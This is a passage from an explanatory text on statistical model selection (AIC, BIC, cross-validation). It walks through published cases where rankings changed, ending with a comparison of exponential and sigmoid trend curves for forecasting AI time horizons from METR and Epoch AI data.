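2. Otherwise, remove the model that the elimination rule selects as worst, and return to step 1.

Lei gives a version for cross-validation that compares each model directly with every rival. It drops a model if some rival leads it by more than a margin, which is the standard error of the difference times a multiplier. The multiplier allows for the number of rivals and is about 2.1 for three rivals at 95 per cent confidence. Suppose that classifiers C and D join A and B on the same 1,000 cases, and that we apply the same margin to their test scores:

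| Model | Accuracy | Points behind A | Standard error | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | – | – | Yes |
| C | 79.4% | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes |
| B | 78.5% | 1.5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| D | 75.0% | 5.0 | 1.1 | No |

D is eliminated because it trails C by 5.0 points, which is more than 2.1 times the standard error of 1.1. B trails C by only 0.9 points with a standard error of 0.8, which is too small a gap to eliminate it. Lei warns against comparing separate intervals for each model's error, because the models' scores on shared cases rise and fall together and the comparison therefore keeps too many models.

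Lei also suggests choosing the simplest model in the set. In linear regression with a fixed number of inputs, the probability that this finds the true model approaches 1 as the data grow, provided that the confidence level also rises towards 100 per cent. Choosing the model with the lowest cross-validation error does not have this property.

An ordinary model confidence set is valid for one sample size. If forecasters recalculate it every month as new outcomes arrive, they risk wrongly excluding the best model each time. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) constructs sets that limit the probability of ever excluding it, however often they recalculate.

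A sensible rule is to call all the models in the set tied, give each one's gap from the leader with its standard error, and then choose among them by cost or simplicity. The report should present that choice as a preference, not a finding about accuracy. It should also give the largest gap consistent with the data. B may trail A by as much as 3.5 points, and if a gap that large would matter to the user, the right response is to collect more test cases.

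### Differences in AIC

People who compare models by AIC usually apply fixed cut-offs to the difference between each model's AIC and the lowest. *Multimodel Inference* (Burnham and Anderson, 2004) popularized the rule that a model within 2 of the lowest AIC has substantial support, one 4 to 7 above it has considerably less, and one more than 10 above it has essentially none. Ecologists use the rule widely. For example, *Variation in recruitment and the establishment of alternative community states* (Petraitis and Dudgeon, 2015) applies it to competing models of a community's development.

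The AIC cut-offs come from treating e^(Δ/2), where Δ is the gap in AIC, as the strength of evidence for the model with the lower AIC. This ratio is 2.7 for a gap of 2, 7.4 for 4, 33 for 7 and 148 for 10. It rises smoothly with the gap, so the cut-offs are arbitrary, and it doesn't account for how much the gap would vary in another sample.

An AIC difference below 2 often means very little. Adding one useless parameter to the best model raises its AIC by 2, minus any chance improvement in fit, so the larger model is always within 2 of the smaller one. Under the rule that models within 2 of the best have substantial support, the larger model would qualify even though its extra parameter is useless.

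Large gaps are more trustworthy when the models are nested and differ by a few parameters. The chance that one useless parameter lowers AIC by more than 10 is only about 0.05 per cent, whatever the sample size. For models that aren't nested, such as one that predicts from age and another from income, the noise in the gap grows with the sample:

standard error of the AIC gap ≈ 2√n × (standard deviation of the per-case differences in log-likelihood)

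With 1,000 cases and a standard deviation of 0.3, this is about 19, so a gap of 10 is only half a standard error.

The cut-offs also depend on the conditions AIC requires. In the earlier example with 50 cases and 40 useless inputs, the plain average predicts better than the model with all 40 inputs, but its expected AIC is 9.5 higher, which puts it close to "essentially no support".

With very large samples, a gap of 10 can be real but too small to matter. Dividing the gap by twice the number of cases gives the estimated difference in log score per case, which is 0.005 with 1,000 cases and 0.000005 with a million.

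## Published comparisons in which the ranking changed

Researchers in several fields have scored the same models by more than one criterion and found that the best-ranked model depended on the criterion. Some of these reversals come from failures described above, such as a penalty that is too small. In others, both criteria worked as intended but measured different things.

### Eye movements and an uncounted map

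When people look at a picture, their gaze pauses on one spot, then jumps to another. Each pause is called a fixation. Schütt, Rothkegel and colleagues (2017), in *Likelihood-based Parameter Estimation and Comparison of Dynamical Cognitive Models*, compared models that predict where the next fixation will land. Their data came from 35 people looking at 30 images, with 13,908 fixations on natural scenes and 13,306 on textures such as grass.

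The main model, SceneWalk, has eight fitted parameters. It starts from a map of where people tend to look in the image, gives more weight to places near the current fixation, and subtracts weight from places the gaze has just visited. The score is the average base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave each fixation, in bits. A model that treats every point on the 128 × 128 grid as equally likely scores −14, and each additional bit doubles the probability given to the observed fixations, on average.

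AIC's penalty for the model's eight parameters lowers its score by at most 0.0008 bits per fixation, and BIC's lowers it by at most 0.0041. Schütt and colleagues also ran five-fold cross-validation, fitting the model to 28 people and 24 images and scoring it on the other seven people and six images. The score fell from −12.08 on the training data to −12.67 on the held-out data, a drop of 0.59 bits, which is about 700 times AIC's correction.

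The map, a smoothed record of where the training observers looked in each image, probably explains most of the drop. The training score partly uses each fixation to predict itself. The map has 16,384 values per image, but none of them count among the eight parameters. The AIC correction would reach 0.59 bits only with more than 5,000 parameters. For the held-out people, the map shows only where others looked, and Schütt and colleagues trace the drop mainly to fixations where few or none of those others had looked. The held-out test was also harder than the one AIC is meant to estimate, because both the people and the images were new.

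A check on the training data did not reveal the problem, because data simulated from the fitted model scored −12.11, almost the same as the real training data.

SceneWalk has an exponent, λ, that sharpens or flattens the attention map, and the choice between fitting λ and fixing it at 1 also depended on the method of comparison. When Schütt and colleagues fitted the model to all the data, λ came out at 0.81, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.79 to 0.84. Fixing λ at 1 would worsen the fit by far more than it reduced the penalty, so AIC and BIC would both be lower, and therefore better, with λ free. On held-out data, freeing λ gave no improvement or made the predictions worse. The interval is misleadingly narrow because it was calculated as if about 27,000 fixations were independent, although they come from only 35 people and 30 images.

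The best variant on held-out data fixed λ at 1 and divided by the inhibition instead of subtracting it. Schütt and colleagues give no standard errors for these comparisons, so the order of the closest variants is uncertain.

### Dose-response curves and a small penalty

According to *A Critical Review of Data Science Applications in Resource Recovery* (2023), R-squared is still the most commonly reported performance measure in research on recovering resources from organic waste, partly because much software computes it by default. In *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, Spiess and Neumeyer (2010) tested how well adjusted R-squared selects among the S-shaped curves that pharmacologists and biochemists use.

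They took 26 points from an S-shaped curve with three parameters, added random noise, and fitted nine S-shaped curves with three to five parameters each. They did this 2,000 times at each of six noise levels. The table shows how often each score selected the curve that had generated the data.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Adjusted R-squared | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 43% | 82% | 83% |
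| 0.1 | 48% | 83% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 49% | 49% |

The scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize extra parameters. With 26 cases, the penalty for a fourth parameter, on the scale of −2 × log-likelihood, is about 1.2 for adjusted R-squared, 3.1 for AICc and 3.3 for BIC. In an ordinary regression of this size, a useless fourth parameter would improve the fit by more than the penalty about 33 per cent of the time for adjusted R-squared, 11 per cent for AICc and 10 per cent for BIC. AICc and BIC performed so similarly because their penalties are nearly equal.

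At the highest noise level, when AICc and BIC selected the wrong model, it was mostly a different three-parameter curve. The noise had obscured the differences in shape, and no penalty on the number of parameters can recover them.

Spiess and Neumeyer also object that R-squared barely differs between good and bad curves. At a noise level of 0.02, the true curve had an average adjusted R-squared of 0.99998, and a wrong curve with three parameters had 0.99958. Adjusted R-squared ranked the two correctly, but both values round to 1.000, even though the wrong curve left about 19 times as much residual variance and its AICc was 78 higher.

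The study measured how often each score found the true curve, not how well the selected curves predicted. Some of the four- and five-parameter candidates contain the true curve as a special case, and each unnecessary parameter in them adds only about 4 per cent of the noise variance to the expected same-input error. For someone who needs predictions, the gap between 43 and 82 per cent therefore overstates the harm of using adjusted R-squared.

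### Decision-making without a held-out test

Psychologists use the two-step task to study planning. A participant chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to a different second choice, and the second choice may earn a reward. The chances of a reward change gradually, so participants have to keep learning.

In *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025) fitted five models to the choices and reaction times of 23 participants. Four were based on active inference, a theory in which people choose actions that balance getting rewards against learning about their surroundings. The full active inference model had 11 parameters, and the other three each left out one of its learning mechanisms. The fifth was based on reinforcement learning.

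The ranking depended on whether AIC or BIC was used. By AIC, the full model was best for an estimated 70 per cent of participants. By BIC, two of the reduced models were best for 44 and 35 per cent. The full model has only one more parameter than either of these. For a participant who completed 200 trials, for example, the penalty for that parameter would be 2 under AIC and 5.3 under BIC. The full model would then have the lower AIC but the higher BIC whenever the extra parameter lowered −2 × log-likelihood by between 2 and 5.3.

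Garrido-Pérez and colleagues kept the full model because of a recovery test. They simulated data from each model, fitted all five models to each simulated dataset, and checked whether the criteria favored the model that had produced the data. When that was the full model, both criteria often favored one of the two reduced models, so a win for a reduced model is weak evidence against the full one. But the test doesn't show that the participants used all the learning mechanisms. The simulations also drew parameter values from the whole range allowed in fitting, and these may not resemble the values that describe real people.

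The paper reports no test on held-out trials. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues assessed what they call predictive accuracy by comparing simulated behaviour with participants' behaviour, but they used the same trials that they had fitted, and the simulations were qualitatively similar for all the models they compared. A direct test would fit each model to a participant's earlier trials and score its predictions of the later ones. Without one, the study can't show whether the model chosen by AIC or the one chosen by BIC predicts better. The researchers repeated their later analyses with the two reduced models and got similar results, so their conclusions about reaction times don't depend much on which model is chosen.

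### Bitcoin prices and forecasts

Baquero and Menezes (2026), in *Bitcoin's Power Law*, report a much larger reversal. They fitted trend curves to the logarithms of 5,699 daily Bitcoin prices from August 2010 to March 2026. One was a power law, in which the price is proportional to a power of the time since Bitcoin began in January 2009. Another was the sum of three S-shaped curves (sigmoids), each representing a wave of adoption.

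They then tested the curves as forecasts. For each 1 January from 2014 to 2024, they refitted every curve to the earlier prices and forecast the price up to 24 months ahead. The errors below are on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so an error of 0.3 means the forecast was off by a factor of two. The "no change" forecast is that the price will stay the same.

| Curve | Parameters | R-squared | AIC | BIC | Error at 1 month | Error at 12 months | Error at 24 months |
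|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sigmoids | 10 | 0.974 | −19 | 48 | 0.281 | 0.762 | 0.805 |
| Degree-9 polynomial | 10 | 0.966 | 1,587 | 1,654 | 0.894 | 251.6 | 6,773 |
| Cubic spline | 10 | 0.965 | 1,749 | 1,815 | 0.235 | 0.591 | 0.724 |
| Power law | 2 | 0.960 | 2,528 | 2,541 | 0.367 | 0.375 | 0.349 |
| One sigmoid | 4 | 0.952 | 3,485 | 3,512 | 0.385 | 0.561 | 0.663 |
| No change | – | – | – | – | 0.087 | 0.510 | 0.675 |

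The three sigmoids rank first by R-squared, AIC and BIC, 2,547 AIC points ahead of the power law. In forecasts 24 months ahead, however, the power law is typically off by a factor of about 2.2 and the three sigmoids by a factor of about 6.4. The polynomial ranks second by every in-sample score but makes absurd forecasts. One month ahead, the best forecast is that the price won't change, because a long-run trend curve can start far from today's price.

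The agreement between AIC and BIC is not much reassurance here, because their penalties for ten parameters (20 and about 86) are both tiny compared with the gaps between the models.

One reason for the reversal is that the daily prices are not independent. The power law's errors on successive days have a correlation of about 0.998. For estimating an average level, n cases with a correlation of ρ between neighbours give about as much information as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent cases, or about six here. The log-likelihood behind AIC treats the 5,699 errors as independent, so it counts a slow drift away from the trend as thousands of separate pieces of evidence.

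Baquero and Menezes checked this with simulated prices that followed a power law plus noise with the same day-to-day correlation. The three sigmoids beat the power law by 4,552 AIC points, a wider margin than with the real prices, even though the simulated data contained no waves.

Baquero and Menezes still argue that the sigmoid shape captures something real, because the three sigmoids also beat the polynomial and the spline, which have ten parameters too. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fit searches for the date of each wave and so may follow slow noise better than the other two curves. Fitting all three to the simulated prices would test this. Baquero and Menezes do have separate evidence for waves, since the sizes of two of the three stay unusually stable when they refit the curve at 41 different dates.

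The second reason is that the forecasts extend beyond the data. Each sigmoid levels off, so the fitted curve predicts that the price will flatten and misses any later wave. The power law keeps rising. Even if the waves are real, fitting them accurately doesn't help predict the next one. Trend curves for AI capabilities have the same problem.

AIC also did badly in choosing among ARIMA models, which forecast a series from its own recent changes and errors. At 24 months, the AIC-selected models had an average error of 2.37, a factor of more than 200. Baquero and Menezes attribute this to AIC's frequent choice of models that extrapolate recent growth. (They say that this happened at nine of the 11 dates, but their list of models shows eight.)

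The forecasts are limited evidence because there are only 11 starting dates and the 24-month periods overlap. In a test of equal accuracy at 24 months, the power law's lead over the three sigmoids has a p-value of 0.049, and its lead over a no-change forecast has a p-value of 0.079. The power law was also a candidate partly because other researchers had already noticed that it fits the price history, which includes most of the test years.

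### Species distributions and neighbouring sites

Dependence between cases made the in-sample scores misleading in the Bitcoin study, and a study of a rodent from Madagascar suggests that it can do the same to scores on held-out data. In *The challenge of modeling niches and distributions for data-poor species*, Galante, Alade and colleagues (2018) mapped suitable habitat for the rodent, *Eliurus majori*, with Maxent, a machine-learning method that compares the climate where people have found a species with the climate of the surrounding region.

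Galante and colleagues had 23 localities and tried 68 combinations of Maxent's settings, which control how flexible the model is. They selected one combination by AICc and one by withholding a locality at a time and comparing the models, first by how rarely they classified the withheld localities as unsuitable and then by AUC. With all 23 localities, selection by AICc led to a model with far fewer parameters than selection by withheld data. They then removed localities within 10 kilometres of another, to reduce the effect of some areas having been searched more than others. With the remaining 13 localities, the two methods led to similar models.

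A likely reason is that in the full dataset many withheld localities were close to a training locality with almost the same climate. A complex model that closely fitted the clusters could predict those localities well even if it captured little about the species. AICc also penalizes complexity severely in samples this small. For ten parameters, its total penalty is about 38 with 23 cases and 130 with 13.

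The study had no independent set of localities for testing the models, so it doesn't show which choice was better with the full dataset. Galante and colleagues judged the models by what they knew about the animal and found them more plausible after filtering, whichever method had selected them. They suggest that AICc may be more robust to uneven sampling, but they tested only one species. They also note that AICc doesn't strictly apply to Maxent, because the effective number of parameters can't be calculated exactly.

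Other ecologists disagree about which method to trust. *Predicting the distributions of predator (snow leopard) and prey (blue sheep)* relies on AICc, citing a comparison by Warren and Seifert in which AICc outperformed AUC-based selection methods. *ENMeval 2.0* (Kass, 2021), a paper on software for tuning such models, reports a survey of studies from 2015 to 2019 and concludes that they relied too heavily on AICc and rarely held out whole regions for testing.

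The measure of accuracy can also change the ranking. *Ecological niche modeling re-examined* compared six modelling methods for the Darwin's fox using six evaluation metrics, and the methods' performance depended on the metric. For example, AUC depends only on how a model ranks places, while AICc depends on the probabilities it gives them.

### Where the rankings agreed

In the same studies, some comparisons gave the same result by every criterion. In the two-step study, the best version of active inference differed between AIC and BIC, but the evidence from both strongly favoured active inference over reinforcement learning. An active inference model was best for an estimated 92 per cent of participants by AIC and 90 per cent by BIC. The eye-movement model outperformed a fixed map of where people look on both training and held-out data, with a lead of 0.75 bits per fixation on the held-out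 data.

On the Bitcoin prices, the power law beat the single sigmoid by 957 AIC points and had lower forecast errors at every horizon. The power law is the simpler curve and it fitted better, so no penalty for complexity could have changed the result. The in-sample scores and the forecasts disagreed when the more flexible curve fitted better.

Cross-validation mostly agreed with AIC on the tutoring models, which had far more answers than parameters. It also mostly agreed with AICc on the forests, networks and regressions when one model was far ahead of the others.

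Even a large AIC lead can be misleading. The three sigmoids led by thousands of AIC points but forecast badly. Their lead was that large because the AIC calculation treated dependent cases as independent.

Baquero and Menezes also fitted a stretched exponential, a three-parameter curve that can imitate a power law. The fit did not use the third parameter, and its R-squared matched the power law's to four decimal places. Its AIC was 2 points worse than the power law's and its BIC 9 points worse. These gaps are just the penalties for the unused parameter. The two curves would make practically the same forecasts, so this disagreement between the measures doesn't matter.

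### Causes of a changed ranking

The table sorts the disagreements by cause. Some cases appear more than once because they have several causes.

| Cause | How it changes the ranking | Examples | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty too small | Useless parameters improve the fit by more than the score charges for them | Adjusted R-squared for dose-response curves; AIC for small networks with 250 cases | Compare AIC with AICc |
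| Wrong parameter count | The count leaves out something that was fitted or searched for | The map in the eye-movement model; forests and boosted trees | List everything that used the outcomes, including maps and searches |
| Dependent cases | In-sample scores count the same evidence many times, or held-out cases have near-copies in the training data | Bitcoin prices; neighbouring rodent localities | Simulate data with the same dependence, or hold out whole groups, regions or periods |
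| Different loss | Each criterion penalizes different mistakes | Tutoring models scored by 0-1 loss; fox habitat models scored by six metrics | Score every model with the loss that matches the intended use |
| Different target | One criterion seeks the true model and another the best predictor, or new cases lie outside the range of the data | Two-step models under AIC and BIC; Bitcoin forecasts | Hold out cases that resemble the ones to be predicted |
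| Tie | The models make nearly the same predictions, so the penalty decides the order | Power law and stretched exponential | Compare the predictions directly |

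## Choosing a trend curve for AI capabilities

Forecasts of AI capabilities influence safety policy and people's choices about education and careers. The best-known ones extend a curve through METR's time horizons. A system's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. The data come from only about 15 record-setting systems, so a small change in the curve or the fitting method can move a forecast by years. METR fitted an exponential, which never levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the same data and concluded that growth may soon stop.

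### METR's exponential

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the current version of METR's original paper, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon by least squares:

ln(time horizon) = a + b × release date

If the natural logarithm of minutes rises in a straight line with slope b, minutes grow exponentially and double every (ln 2)/b. For frontier systems from GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in April 2025, the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval from 166 to 240 days.

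According to Ge and colleagues, METR reports an R-squared of 0.98 for this kind of fit. This is less impressive than it looks, because any curve that follows a very large rise accounts for most of the variance. GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds and o3's was 110 minutes, a rise of almost 12 doublings. If the systems were spread evenly over that range, an R-squared of 0.98 on the log scale would still allow a typical error of about 40 per cent.

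The slope of the line is more reliable than the individual horizons, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor, such as one from an easy batch of tasks, moves the line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which might change the slope.

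METR also considered other curves. On data up to March 2025, a straight line in minutes and a hyperbola both fitted much worse than the exponential. METR rejected the logistic curve, or sigmoid, because it saw no sign of growth slowing, and because the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential. Suppose the ceiling is C, the growth rate is k and the turning point is at time T:

time horizon = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − T)))

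Long before T, the sigmoid is almost exactly C × e^(−kT) × e^(kt), so the data determine the product C × e^(−kT) but barely constrain the ceiling C. For example, two sigmoids that start out identical but have ceilings of 10 and 1,000 hours differ by only 5 per cent when the horizon reaches about half an hour. Small errors in the data can therefore change the estimated ceiling enormously.

Kwa and colleagues extended their line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80 per cent interval about two years wide. If growth followed the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, the date would more likely be 2027 or even late 2026, but the evidence for that trend came from only seven systems. They note that the interval leaves out most of the uncertainty, because it holds only if the trend continues and the tasks resemble real work.

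### A sigmoid with its turning point in the past

Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to 15 systems, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the three parameters that minimized the squared error in minutes. The fitted turning point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

In-sample scores would strongly favour the sigmoid. Putting these errors into the AICc formula gives it a lead of about 34 points, even after the penalty for its extra parameter. But this comparison is valid only if both curves minimize the same squared error. METR's line minimizes squared error in logarithms, so scoring it in minutes puts it at a disadvantage.

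A curve fitted in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest systems, while one fitted in logarithms gives the early systems equal weight. If a curve gave GPT-4 a horizon of 1 minute instead of METR's estimate of 5.4, it would be wrong by a factor of five, but the squared error in minutes would be only 19. A 10 per cent error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives a squared error of about 300.

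The exponential's large error also comes partly from growth that was faster than its trend. METR's estimate for o3 is 94 minutes, well above the long-run trend of roughly one hour at its release. That single miss accounts for about a quarter of the exponential's error of 340, so the sigmoid's better score is not by itself evidence of a slowdown.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate model, in which a system's horizon is the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem before answering. They tried three shapes for the two components:

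| Curve | What the fit optimized | Mean squared error in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Squared error in minutes | 27 |
| Product of sigmoids | Likelihood of the task results | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in logarithms | 340 |
| Product of splines | Likelihood of the task results | 512 |
| Product of exponentials | Likelihood of the task results | 2,875 |

In the last row, the product of exponentials has eight times the error of METR's exponential, even though it includes that exponential as the special case where the reasoning boost is zero. If both had minimized the same error, the larger model could not have fitted worse. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how closely each fitting method matched the error measure used for scoring, so the comparison can support only weak conclusions.

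Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different losses make the comparison unfair and that they evaluated every curve in-sample. They say that continued exponential growth is plausible and that they aim to show how fragile existing forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous one. They make a good case that those forecasts are fragile, but their date for the turning point is weakly supported. Only three of the 15 systems came out after 6 June 2025, and the 95 per cent interval for the last of them runs from 81 to 411 minutes.

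### The ceiling and the systems that followed

The sigmoid forecasts a ceiling of about 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours, which later data can test. At the turning point the fraction in the formula is C/(1 + 1), so the ceiling is twice the horizon at that date. The curve is at about 100 minutes there, between the two nearest systems, o3 (94 minutes, April 2025) and Grok 4 (109 minutes, July 2025).

In December 2025, before Ge and colleagues' paper appeared in February 2026, METR published a higher estimate of 289 minutes for the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the paper's 15 systems. One system with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes could not refute the ceiling. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours.

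The table compares that estimate with three forecasts. The second traces Kwa and colleagues' line back from mid-2029, when it reaches a one-month horizon. The third starts at o3 and uses the 143-day doubling time they report for 2024 systems.

| Curve | Horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid | At most about 3.3 hours |
| Exponential doubling every 207 days | About 2.6 hours |
| Exponential from o3, doubling every 143 days | About 7.7 hours |
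| METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

The two main candidates, the sigmoid and the slow exponential, both gave predictions that were far too low. The sigmoid came slightly closer, but it was fitted to seven more months of data. Only the faster exponential's prediction falls inside the interval.

The comparison is not quite like for like, because METR changed its task suite in January 2026, increasing it from 170 tasks to 228. METR's estimate for GPT-5 then rose from 138 to 214 minutes, or 55 per cent, and its estimate for o3 rose from 94 to 121 minutes. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the full 55 per cent brings it to about 5.2 hours, which is still just below the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval.

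This is strong evidence against a ceiling of three to five hours, but not against levelling off in general. Refitting the sigmoid with newer systems will give a later turning point and a higher ceiling. The product of sigmoids is harder to test, because it puts the turning point for reasoning in June 2026 and stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026.

### A doubling time that depends on the starting year

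The exponential has a similar weakness, since its slope depends on which systems the analyst includes. METR's figures from January 2026 show this:

| Systems released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first figure for the new tasks uses the old estimates for systems from before 2023. A doubling time of 196 days means growth of about 3.6 times a year, and 89 days means about 17 times. The choice of starting year affects the estimated growth rate more than the change of tasks does. The starting year is in effect a parameter that the analyst sets by hand, and neither R-squared nor AIC penalizes it.

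Kinniment and colleagues conclude in METR's November 2026 update that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports in its account of the update that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, so growth in those capabilities had not levelled off a year and a half after the sigmoid's turning point.

People who expected exponential growth also underestimated it. Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a range from 15 to 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. METR could not have checked the forecast precisely with its January task suite, because it considers estimates above 16 hours from that suite unreliable.

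*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates growth at about tenfold a year but predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, on the grounds that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, will by then account for a sizable share of computing spending, leaving less room to increase that share quickly. Because the forecast gives a cause and a date, later estimates could show it to be wrong.

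### A hyperbola that won on the wrong scale

A dispute on the forum LessWrong in 2025 shows how much the scale of the error can matter. One contributor suggested that time horizons might be heading for infinity at a definite date T:

time horizon = C / (T − t)^q

With q = 1, the curve is a hyperbola, and its mean squared error was about a third of the exponential's. The fitted T was November 2025 with q = 1, May 2026 with q = 2, and November 2026 with q = 3.

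Another contributor found that the hyperbola had been fitted by minimizing squared error in hours, but the exponential by minimizing squared error in the logarithm of hours, the same mismatch as in Ge and colleagues' comparison. The second contributor refitted the exponential in hours and got a total error of 0.107, against 0.141 for the curve with q = 2. The first contributor added a correction to the post.

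The original results already contained a hint of this. The curves fitted better as they became more like the exponential they were meant to replace, with the error falling as q rose to 40. If T moves further away as q increases, the formula approaches an ordinary exponential, because (1 − x/q)^(−q) approaches e^x.

Later data are consistent with this. In January 2026, two months after the first of the three dates, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours.

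### Epoch AI's backtest

The comparisons so far use the data the curves were fitted to, or a handful of later systems. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more systematic test. To find out whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well they predicted results that were not used to fit them.

| Curve | Formula for the score y at time t | Implied growth |
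|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump and a new rate |
| Line with a possible break | One line, or two joined at a break | One change of rate |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slowly accelerating |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Accelerating |
| Power law | a + b(t + s)^p | Accelerating |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Accelerating fast |
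| Hyperbola | a + b/(T − t) | Infinite at time T |

For time horizons, y is the logarithm of the horizon. A single straight line in y is METR's exponential trend, and an exponential in y means the horizon's doubling time keeps shrinking.

The analysts used expanding-window validation, which repeats the train-test split by date that is usual for forecasts. They fitted each curve to the results up to an early cut-off date and scored its predictions of the later results. They then added the next result to the training data and repeated the process until no results were left to predict.

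Epoch AI measured the root mean squared error for the next result and for all results within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months of the cut-off. It chose six months as the main measure in advance, which prevented it from picking whichever interval favoured a particular curve. It also prepared the data in four ways, such as using only record-setting systems or giving each day equal weight, so that a burst of releases would not dominate the score. Its broad conclusions were the same each time.

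| Measure | First cut-off | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score | June 2024 | Progress accelerated |
| METR's 50% time horizon, in logarithms | January 2024 | Progress accelerated |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Progress accelerated |
| WeirdML V2, machine-learning problems with five attempts and no tools | January 2025 | No acceleration; the single line was best |

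The pair of lines was the best curve for the first three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their systems for WeirdML's restricted conditions. It also notes that only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the test might have missed an acceleration.

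The winning curve benefited somewhat from hindsight. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so a forecaster working at the first cut-off for time horizons, in January 2024, would have had no reason to propose a separate line for reasoning models. Refitting a curve at each cut-off keeps later results out of its parameters, but the analysts still chose the candidate curves in 2026.

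The list also lacks a curve that could represent a plateau like Ge and colleagues', though two of the candidates could represent slower growth. A sigmoid would have been an obvious addition.

### Why several curves stayed in the running

After finding the curve with the lowest average error on each measure, Epoch AI removed one result at a time, or one block containing a tenth of the days, and ranked the curves again. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5 per cent of these reruns as one of the best performers. Several accelerating curves qualified on each of the three measures, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

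The 5 per cent rule is lenient with so few results. METR's January 2026 estimates included 11 record-setting systems, so each rerun, which leaves out one system, counts for 9 per cent of the total. A single influential system can therefore put a rival curve in the set. Epoch AI calls the check approximate and not a formal test. Unlike a model confidence set, it has no stated probability of including the best curve.

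The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion by another route. It fits task difficulty and each system's ability together, using item-response theory, and lets ability follow one of four trends over time. Their leave-one-out scores differ by at most about 6 points, but their forecasts are years apart:

| Trend in ability | Parameters | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
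|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

Some forecasters use the 125-year horizon as the point at which AI could automate coding. The dates are averages, and the 95 per cent interval for the quadratic trend's last date runs from July 2028 to March 2032.

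The near-tie in leave-one-out scores may be weak evidence about how well the trends forecast. Leave-one-out scoring normally withholds one result at a time, here one system's attempt at a task. The system's other results still reveal its ability, so the trend over time hardly affects the prediction. Withholding every result from the newest systems would test the trends more directly, but would leave fewer systems for fitting them.

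A METR researcher replied that only the linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law were likely to fit the data back to 2019. When the reanalysis added the older systems, the scores moved even closer together, to within about 3 points. The reanalysis also reports that smooth trends of any kind fit poorly around a visible kink in 2024, which agrees with Epoch AI's finding that two lines did best.

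### What six months of accuracy can settle

A six-month backtest can eliminate curves that go wrong quickly. It would probably have eliminated the 3.3-hour ceiling and any hyperbola that reaches infinity within the test period. It has much less power to distinguish between curves that bend gently.

Suppose that the time horizon currently doubles in four months. On one curve the doubling time stays the same. On another each doubling takes 10 per cent longer than the last, and on a third it takes 10 per cent less time. The horizon would grow by these factors:

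| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthens by 10% each time | 2.7 | 15 | 106 |
| Stays at four months | 2.8 | 23 | 512 |
| Shortens by 10% each time | 2.9 | 51 | 3.8 million |

After six months, neighbouring curves are within 5 per cent of each other. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 on the new tasks runs from about half the estimate to 2.3 times it, so measuring one system could not show which curve is right. The steady and accelerating curves take about 18 months to differ by a factor of 2.3.

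Running the test at many cut-off dates adds less evidence than the number of dates suggests, because only four non-overlapping six-month periods fit between January 2024 and Epoch AI's report in April 2026. The arrival of reasoning models affected most of them. The results therefore show which curve predicted best during that one event, but not how often such events happen. Ge and colleagues' argument depends on that frequency, because their model predicts a plateau unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning comes along.

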